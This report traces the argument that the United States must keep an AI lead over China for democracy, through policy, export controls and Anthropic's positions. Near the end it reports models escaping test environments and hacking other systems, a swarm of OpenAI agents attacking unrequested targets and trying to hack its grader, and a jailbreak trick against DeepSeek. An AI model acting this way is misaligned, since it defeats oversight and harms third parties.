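# The claim that the United States must keep its lead in AI for democracy, and its part in arguments about an AI race

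## What the claim says and how it entered American policy

Since about 2017, American officials, AI companies and some researchers have argued that the United States and other democracies must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI), so that democratic rather than authoritarian values shape the technology. This report calls that argument "the claim". Presidents of both parties have based policy on some version of it. It is part of the case for American limits on chip sales to China, and AI companies often raise it when legislators propose to regulate them.

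A country's lead is how far its AI is ahead of another country's. Analysts usually give it in months, meaning the time the follower would need to match the leader's best current models. Sometimes they give it as a ratio of compute, the computing power (mainly advanced chips) that developers use to train and run AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Export controls, in this debate, are the U.S. and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across almost all domains.

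### Five premises

People tend to state the claim in a sentence or two, which hides that it depends on at least five assumptions. A reader can accept some of them and doubt others.

1. A rival seeks the same thing. If China's leaders mainly want to spread useful AI through factories and hospitals, the United States may be racing against nobody.
2. Being ahead gives lasting power. In the strong version the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. In weaker versions it gains some years of military or economic edge. If followers catch up within months and nothing irreversible happens in between, the lead is worth much less.
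3. The leader's values shape the technology. AI from a democracy has to turn out better for democracy than AI from elsewhere, either through the way it behaves or through what its owners do with it.
4. Slowing down forfeits the lead. Months that the leader spends on testing, regulation or a pause have to be months that the rival gains.
5. Whoever builds the AI controls it. This depends on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If nobody can align a very capable system, it matters a good deal less which country built it.

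In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) break the view they attack into four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon; sole control of AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or probably will. The assumption about timing has no counterpart in the list above. Officials don't seem to need it for their use of the claim, since President Trump made a version of the claim in a 2019 order that never mentions AGI. But it affects how well supported the premise about lasting power is. They point out that without a decisive advantage to be won, the contest has no end point and the losers may eventually catch up, which is why, in their example, there is no GDP race.

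They also explain why the view pushes both sides toward speed. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race. If neither does, each scores 3. If both do, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each country then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it misdescribes the real situation, but it is still a useful picture of the claim, partly because it shows where the premise about control comes in. The lone racer scores 4 only if it controls what it has built.

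People who accept all five premises can still draw different conclusions about what to do. Some think the United States should go faster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Export controls follow from the idea that a country can also keep its lead by slowing its rival. Others think the leader should use some of the time its lead provides to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win, titled one section of his 2024 essay "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", according to a course page at Aalborg University. Many advocates combine these conclusions, but keeping a lead conflicts with using it for safety, because each month of caution makes the lead smaller.

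### Beijing's plan and Washington's first answer

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for AI up to 2030. DigiChina, a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy, translated it into English as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The plan set targets for three dates. By 2020 China's AI would match the world's most advanced, and its core AI industry would be worth more than 150 billion renminbi. By 2025 some of its AI technologies would lead the world, and the industry would be worth more than 400 billion. By 2030 China would be the "world's primary AI innovation center", with an industry worth more than 1 trillion.

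Parts of China's plan support the view that it is a rival. The plan aims to build a "first-mover advantage", calls AI a new focus of international competition and ties it to national defense. It also says AI will help the state "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to maintain social stability, which sounds a lot like surveillance to a liberal reader. Other passages give less cause for alarm. The plan states that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It calls for companies to choose the technical direction and promises "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. The plan is strong evidence that China's government wanted to lead in AI as an industry and a strategic technology, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Beijing was pursuing AGI or a decisive strategic advantage.

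The Chinese state had not started the AI boom either. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set its "attention-grabbing" goal, and that the bureaucracy was only then starting to act.

Americans in technology and defense quickly noticed the plan. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, dates American fears of losing to China from its release. An early example it gives is a sponsored article in The Atlantic, in which the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The history argues that companies later exaggerated the race for their own benefit. Its dating does not depend on that argument, since American officials themselves kept citing the 2030 goal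 for years.

Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on February 11, 2019. In it he called continued American leadership in AI of paramount importance to economic and national security and to shaping how AI develops worldwide in a manner "consistent with our Nation's values, policies, and priorities". The order already rested on the premise that the leading country's values shape the technology. Trump referred repeatedly to civil liberties and privacy, but he never used the words "democracy" or "democratic". He also didn't name China, and wrote only of "strategic competitors" and adversarial nations.

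The order did not name China, but GovLoop's *Trump Executive Order* presented it as a response to doubts about whether China was overtaking the United States. The order's measures were mild by later standards. Trump asked agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, open up government data, train workers, develop technical standards and lower barriers to using AI. He also asked for a plan, classified if necessary, to protect the American advantage.

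### The commission and the chip controls

Two years later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan, 15-member body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, stated the claim much more fully. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China, and that this was "also a values competition". They took seriously China's ambition to pass the United States within a decade, and they called its domestic use of AI a chilling precedent for anyone who cherishes individual liberty.

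Yet the commission did not assume that an American win would be enough to protect democracy. It wrote that technology had also fueled extremism at home, and that democracies would have to build privacy protection into AI and agree on norms for its use. Its version of the premise about values is more demanding than that of most later speakers, because it holds that the leader's values shape AI only if the leader works at it.

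NSCAI's strategy chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, is unusually plain about why Chinese progress should worry Americans. The commissioners wrote that China's research papers, start-ups and telecoms networks would raise no security concern, except that the country "is led by a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". That clause gives two reasons, the kind of regime and the threat to American interests, but the commissioners did not say which one made China's progress a concern. They thought the United States was still ahead but that the gap was closing quickly.

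Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion in federal research money and perhaps $35 billion to revive domestic chip manufacturing. The strategy chapter recommended "targeted disentanglement" from China in sensitive sectors rather than a general break, along with regular high-level talks with Beijing on emerging technologies.

The Biden administration took up the theme early. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2021) told the commission's summit in July 2021 that the stakes in what Europeans called a "systemic rivalry" included networks of surveillance that monitor and punish people at scale. Sullivan (2022) made his best-known statement on technology in a later *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, on September 16, 2022, declaring that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

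Sullivan's statement was about export controls and certain foundational technologies, with advanced logic and memory chips as his example. Elsewhere in the speech, he named AI as one of several computing technologies, which he listed alongside biotechnology and clean energy. He was announcing a change from the old "sliding scale" standard, under which the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The new aim has no such limit, because a lead can always be larger.

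Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department announced new export controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The Bureau tied them to Sullivan's phrase at a public briefing on October 13, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022).

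The controls act at several points in the supply chain:

- Exporters need a license to sell China the most advanced computing chips. One threshold in Arnold & Porter's summary is a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.
- They also need one for equipment bound for Chinese plants that make advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. Where a Chinese company owns the plant, the Bureau presumes that it will refuse.
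- Americans need a license to help such plants with development or production.
- Some chips from third countries fall under the rules too, if their makers relied on American technology. Without this, China could have bought the same chips elsewhere.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's release, officials justified these measures by citing China's use of such chips for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler pointed to China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which the State Council had published five years earlier, and said that American technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation". Neither the release nor Sullivan's speech mentions AGI.

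Transformer gives a somewhat different account, in which worry about AGI, and about the power it would give whoever had it first, was part of the motive for the controls. Its evidence is mostly biographical. Citing WIRED, it traces the key work on the controls to a small group of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford and then at the NSCAI, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Their backgrounds make the AGI motive plausible for some individuals, but they are weaker evidence than the published reasons, military strength and surveillance, which would have been enough for a government that expected no AGI.

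### Superintelligence enters the argument

According to Transformer, senior Biden officials grew more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and three ideas spread in Washington: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and the first to have it would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner (2024) combined these ideas in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published that June. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum sets out the argument. AGI would speed up AI research, leading to superintelligence about a year later. Superintelligence would then speed up the rest of science and technology, giving whoever had it a decisive military advantage. China could still get there first, in the essay's view, and the result might be a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. The essay's abstract, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab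 (2024) posted for a talk, states that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

Aschenbrenner changed the claim a good deal. In 2019 and 2021 it was about a long competition in research, industry and arms, in which a country could fall behind and recover. He described a single prize a few years away, and expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Many of Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposals had little to do with speed. He put security first because a rival could steal the American lead. He accused American labs of handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported his forecast that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. He also called reliable control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, so his premise that the builder controls the AI depended on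 that research succeeding. He also had money at stake, since he later founded an investment firm focused on AGI, whose fund is worth more than $1.5 billion according to Aalborg University's page.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case to a wider public in The Washington Post that July. Ma (2024) reported that Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described a strategic choice. Losey (2024) quotes his description of the two possible futures. In one, the United States and allied nations spread the technology's benefits. In the other, which he called authoritarian, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to entrench themselves and extend their reach. Altman moved from democracy to "our values" within a sentence, as if they were the same thing.

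The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists four requests from Altman: better security, more physical infrastructure, a commercial diplomacy for AI, and new models for global norms. He wanted better security so that "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models", as Lockwood quotes him in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He also wanted public-private partnerships to build infrastructure that would give American firms computing power. OpenAI is one of those firms, so Altman was asking for things his company needed, though that does not make his argument wrong.

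In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. Its title lists three aims that the administration evidently saw as compatible: advancing American leadership in AI, using AI for national security, and fostering the safety and trustworthiness of AI.

In private, officials may have put more weight on the first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that "every background conversation we had with President Biden's high command came back to China". According to the reporters, officials calculated every move to stop China from getting to powerful AI first. These unnamed officials were in their last weeks in office and had reason to present their decisions as one coherent strategy, but their account does agree with the chip rules and Sullivan's public statements. Sullivan later described the approach of the later Biden years, on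 the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough that it did not become a conflict.

### Democracy, national values, dominance

The stated purpose of the lead changed when Trump returned to office. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed on January 23, opens with a demand that AI systems be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This demand reflects values that Americans argue about among themselves, and it has no obvious bearing on China. The order's policy sentence, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, commits the country to "sustain and enhance" its global AI dominance. It gives human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes, but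 not democracy.

Trump's administration used the word "dominance" again in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The order in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes America as being in "a race for global technology dominance". The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order issued in December, promises that American leadership will bring "dominance across many domains". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in June, is milder and describes the goal of a new order as ensuring that the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation".

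Nearly all of these documents appeal to both democracy and power, so they do not show a simple shift from one to the other. The Biden administration defended its chip controls largely on military grounds, and Trump's own 2019 order said more about civil liberties than about rivals. The purpose a document emphasizes still affects who has reason to accept the claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the view that a nation should race out of self-interest from the view that it morally ought to, which requires that its victory be much better for the world. An American government that wants dominance for its own sake can drop the premise about values. But the claim gives Germans or Indians, who would not obviously benefit from American dominance, a reason to support an American lead only if that premise is true.

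## The case for winning by moving fast

Many people who want an American lead think the best way to keep it is to build AI quickly, sell it widely and regulate it lightly. Trump and several of his advisers hold this view, along with Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and some prominent technology investors.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made this case in a June 2023 essay. He thought people could handle many of the familiar risks of AI. For example, they could counter faked AI content by building systems to verify who and what is real (Guzman, 2023). He wrote that the "single greatest risk" was that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not, in a passage reproduced on buchman.co.il. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to spread its AI abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such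 as TikTok. The next month, he said that talk about AI in Washington becomes "a completely different conversation" once somebody brings up China (Fortune, 2023).

Andreessen's ranking makes moving fast a safety measure. If Chinese dominance is the worst possible outcome, a rule that slows American developers increases the biggest danger to reduce smaller ones. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be at least as bad won't accept the ranking, so the argument is only as strong as Andreessen's reasons for playing down the other risks.

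### From a short lead to few rules

The argument assumes that the lead is short. David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI czar and still advises him, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before release much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A year earlier he had put the gap at three to six months. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, the White House then explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Both figures are rough, but taken at face value they suggest that the lead held or even grew a little in a year when he was warning that America could lose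 it.

Sacks had a better example in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. It beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal pre-approval of models. Kimi K3 is decent evidence that the lead is short, at least in some skills, but poor evidence that regulation was shortening it. Federal pre-approval was still a proposal, and the order Trump had signed in June only set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release.

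The case also assumes that China will not stop. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Sacks made the same point about rules, which bind only the companies within their reach. Moonshot planned to publish K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters, run it and alter it. American regulators have no direct control over such a release. Sacks's point is hard to dispute, but Bessent simply asserted that Beijing would refuse every agreement to slow down.

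The argument also requires that rules slow AI development, and Cruz offers history as evidence. In remarks published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He credited technology and shale energy, and blamed Europe's "prior approval" approach to regulation for its near absence of major technology companies. But shale has nothing to do with how Europe regulated the internet, and technology companies may have done better in America for other reasons, such as easier access to capital. The comparison might show that heavy regulation stunts an industry over three decades, but it is weak evidence about whether three months of safety testing would end a lead of six to nine months.

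The remaining step in the argument is that power follows from capability. Bessent took this furthest in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow". In his view, neither American defenses nor Israel's Iron Dome missile shield would count for much. Cruz added the premise about values in his statement to a September 2025 hearing, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*. He argued that how AI is used and governed around the world will reflect the nation that leads, and that a Chinese victory risks "an order built on surveillance and coercion".

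Some evidence supports that fear. Frederick and Denton (2023), in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted 296 Chinese surveillance relationships in 96 countries. One example is a network of more than 4,000 cameras that Huawei helped build for Ecuador's police and intelligence services. They concluded that America should lead rather than cooperate with Beijing. But they also asked for guardrails and for AI whose decisions people can audit, so fearing Chinese surveillance doesn't necessarily mean wanting few rules.

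### The order and the Action Plan

Trump's order of January 23, 2025 dealt mostly with undoing President Biden's AI policies. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance. He gave them 180 days to write their own plan.

They delivered it in July. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The law firm Katten counted over 90 federal policy actions in the plan, which fall under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

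*America's AI Action Plan* calls for agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. It would also steer some federal money away from states with AI laws it considers burdensome. Under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", it proposes faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants, because, according to the White House's summary page, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The infrastructure argument seems stronger than the one about safety rules. A data center that waits two years for electricity loses two years of computing, whereas the delay from a safety test depends on how long the test takes and whether other work can continue meanwhile.

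Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, follows an idea in the plan. A company could ask to have an obstructive federal regulation waived or modified for two years, under a written agreement to reduce risks to health and consumers. Cruz denied that this was a free pass. In an earlier hearing announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to copy European regulation.

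People in this camp accept some safety work. Sacks has called Anthropic's Mythos model the equivalent of a cyber weapon and says he would address risks "in a targeted way". In the Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio ask a federal center to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with their developers. They reason that because America leads, its adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers. They would also require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, rather than rely on voluntary promises. So they accept binding rules for a specific danger but oppose a general requirement that AI models be approved before release.

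The plan describes winning differently from Bessent. Its introduction states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Winning in this sense means having the largest market share, which a country can gain or lose gradually, and the argument doesn't depend on AGI or a decisive strategic advantage. But if market share is the goal, it is less obvious that every month at the frontier matters. The White House identifies slow adoption, rather than a shortage of capable models, as the main bottleneck, and attributes it partly to distrust of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. If that is right, some rules might help America win by giving hospitals and banks a reason to trust the AI they buy.

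### Answers to the calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier development so that safety work could catch up. Several rivals, including Altman, expressed support. Trump responded the next day in Ireland. He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and said that winning would itself help address the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He told reporters, "But whoever wins with AI wins," and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

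He did not explain how winning would make AI safer. The most charitable reading is that a leader can set standards for everyone else and can use its best models to defend against bad ones. Neither advantage helps much if the danger comes from the leader's own models. That was the concern in September, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped secure test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

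Trump and Sacks also questioned the motives of the people asking for a slowdown. Trump called the concerns "a hoax" and wondered when the leaders of an industry had ever asked for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer ones. These explanations conflict, because regulation that bankrupts the big AI companies cannot also entrench them. Sacks also suggested that the companies fear lawsuits if a model enables a damaging cyberattack. That seems plausible, and the danger could still be real.

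Sacks's more substantive reply was that any company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down on its own. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that America cannot slow down alone because China would overtake it. A company that slows down alone faces the same problem with its competitors, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. If all the leading American companies took Sacks's advice, the country would lose the months that he says count.

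The administration was less united than these statements suggest. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* described continuing conflict between officials who wanted stronger safety measures and others who feared stifling innovation.

### Selling chips to China

The camp's sharpest internal dispute is over whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants to sell more there so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. The reasoning is that developers write software around the chips they have, so if Washington cuts them off, they will switch to Huawei's chips and give Huawei the customers and revenue it needs to improve. Sacks pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House. When harder-line critics objected, he replied, "I consider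 myself to be a China hawk", according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

The critics agree that there is a race but draw the opposite conclusion about chips. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants America to keep "a decisive lead". Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a policy group, told the committee in April 2026 that compute is the most important input to winning. He compared selling China cutting-edge AI chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026).

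The Action Plan is closer to the critics' position. It calls denying adversaries advanced compute a matter of national security, and recommends checking the location of exported chips and extending controls to the components of chipmaking machines. The administration's decisions have been looser. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to sell the H20 to China, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, but in July it said it would grant the licenses. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that is worried about AI risk and critical of this camp, Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry.

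Beijing's response is a problem for Huang's theory, because it shows that a government that foresees dependence on American chips can refuse it. The refusal also means that the H200 approval has probably helped China less than critics feared. But Chinese companies still want American chips. 80,000 Hours reports that this year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and that they rent top chips in data centers abroad. It expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If so, China already depends heavily on American technology, even without large H200 sales. And since American cloud companies are short of chips, American buyers will take most of the ones Nvidia doesn't sell to China.

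80,000 Hours thinks the race argument starts to fail here, because some of the people who say every month counts want to sell China more computing power. It also points to their financial interests. Nvidia profits from the sales, and The New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy, though he says ethics officials approved. A more generous explanation is that the two wings mean different things by winning. Sales to China help the United States win if winning means having the largest ecosystem, but they hurt if it means having the most capable models, because they help China catch up. Sacks uses both meanings, and "every month counts" refers to the second.

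Some of the decisions may have had little to do with either theory. China controls much of the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and it has used that control to win trade concessions. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the administration had held off on harsher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and on sanctions against Chinese companies that copied American models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Washington "has to tread carefully" now that Beijing can retaliate.

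### Selling American AI to everyone else

Exports fit both meanings of winning more easily. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio proposed that the Commerce Department invite groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards. Commerce would choose the groups, then work with the State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other agencies to arrange deals with countries willing to join an American AI alliance. The buyers would have to meet American security requirements. One of the executive orders Trump issued alongside the plan promotes these exports, according to *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy*.

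*America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, makes the fullest argument for this approach. It objects to the "Diffusion Rule" of early 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The rule put many allies in the second tier, under strict limits, which they resented. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were offering capable models that anyone could download. The paper argues that a country that can't buy American AI will build on Chinese AI and may stay with it for years.

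Events since then give this some support. Huawei has bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government, and NDTV reported that Washington was scrambling to make a counteroffer. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Chinese open models accounted for 41 percent of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more than the American share. American models were still months ahead in performance. China was gaining users anyway, mainly because its models were cheap and free to adapt, so a longer American lead would not necessarily win them back. The Action Plan's support for American open-weight models addresses that problem more directly than faster frontier development would.

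## The case for a lead that leaves room for caution

Other supporters of an American lead want it so that American developers have room to slow down. They agree with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they think developers could also lose control of their own AI. If the two countries are level, neither can stop to fix a dangerous model without letting the other pull ahead, whereas a country that is well ahead can pause and still be in front when it resumes.

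Dario Amodei and his company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have done the most to develop this position. It has changed a good deal since 2024, mainly in how much of a slowdown it involves.

### From an alliance of democracies to a safety margin

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" for protecting democracy, in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure the supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, so that more countries would want to join. The strategy did not include slowing down AI development.

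Amodei returned to the idea of the coalition in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He suggested that a nation three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Coalition members would share chips freely with one another, deny them to outsiders and renounce AI-powered repression. By then he also wanted members to coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks.

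Amodei first connected the lead to caution in public in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He said he had held the view for a long time. Opponents of AI legislation were arguing that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He proposed making the lead longer and then using part of it. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its own systems safe, which would still leave it 18 months in front. He admitted the plan might be futile.

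A lead gives a country time for safety work, but that work uses up the lead. The country can extend its lead by building faster or by holding its rival back. Building faster leaves less time for careful work, so Amodei preferred export controls, which widen the gap without requiring as much acceleration. He still expected some acceleration to be necessary. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal op-ed, he and the former White House official Matt Pottinger called for "proactive development efforts" as well as strong controls.

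He told ChinaTalk that he did not see the same problem among Western companies, because one law can bind them all. No authority can bind both the United States and China. He thought the two countries should try to cooperate, but doubted they would agree to much without overwhelming evidence of danger. He told advocates of a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence.

Anthropic's public statements in 2025 were mostly about keeping the lead. After the Paris AI Action Summit in February, it named three issues that governments had neglected: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and economic disruption. It did not explain how keeping democracies ahead would help with the security risks. In June, co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee that Chinese models had the same dangerous abilities as American ones but lacked the safeguards. Clark (2025)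 added that the main intervention Anthropic could find in the Chinese models was to make them conform to Communist Party doctrine. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden technology adviser, testified for Anthropic in December. Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

### Two scenarios for 2028

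Anthropic's fullest account of the lead is *2028*, published in May 2026. It describes "two scenarios for global AI leadership" in 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and disrupted distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with major new abilities in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell AI to few countries apart from some autocracies, and the United States has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

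In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing adopts AI faster than democracies do, so its economy and army gain more from slightly weaker models. Chinese military hackers have deeper access to critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries, running models that are cheap and good enough.

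The company divides the competition into four fronts: which countries have the most capable models ("intelligence"), which use AI best at home, which supply the rest of the world, and which stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important and says little about stability. It dislikes the word "race" because it expects the contest to have no finish line.

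In May 2026 Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would be a large increase. The company thinks such a lead is possible because the United States has more compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimate is that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, so Anthropic expects the advantage to compound. It attributes the small gap in models to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and distillation.

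The paper makes its case for caution in a short passage on neck-and-neck competition. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. To support this, the paper cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

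Those figures are a reason to worry about China leading, but they don't show that a close race makes anyone careless. Formal models of races only partly support that claim. Better evidence for it comes from 2026, when Sacks used the success of Kimi K3 to argue against regulation. But his own estimate of the lead had grown by then, and he still opposed federal pre-approval. A larger lead may make caution possible without persuading the people in charge to be cautious.

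Anthropic made three requests of policymakers:

1. Close the loopholes in controls on chips, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
2. Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for example by making clear that it is illegal and helping companies share information about attacks.
3. Promote exports of American AI.

None of these would make an American developer more careful. In the favorable scenario the lead is still growing, so nobody seems to be giving up much of it for safety, and neither scenario includes a serious failure of an American model. Anthropic did say it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expects to go best when the United States is far ahead.

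### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei added the case for caution over the following months. In his June essay he asked for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block unsafe ones, both modeled on aviation regulation. In September he went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, without halting training.

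Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face that July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

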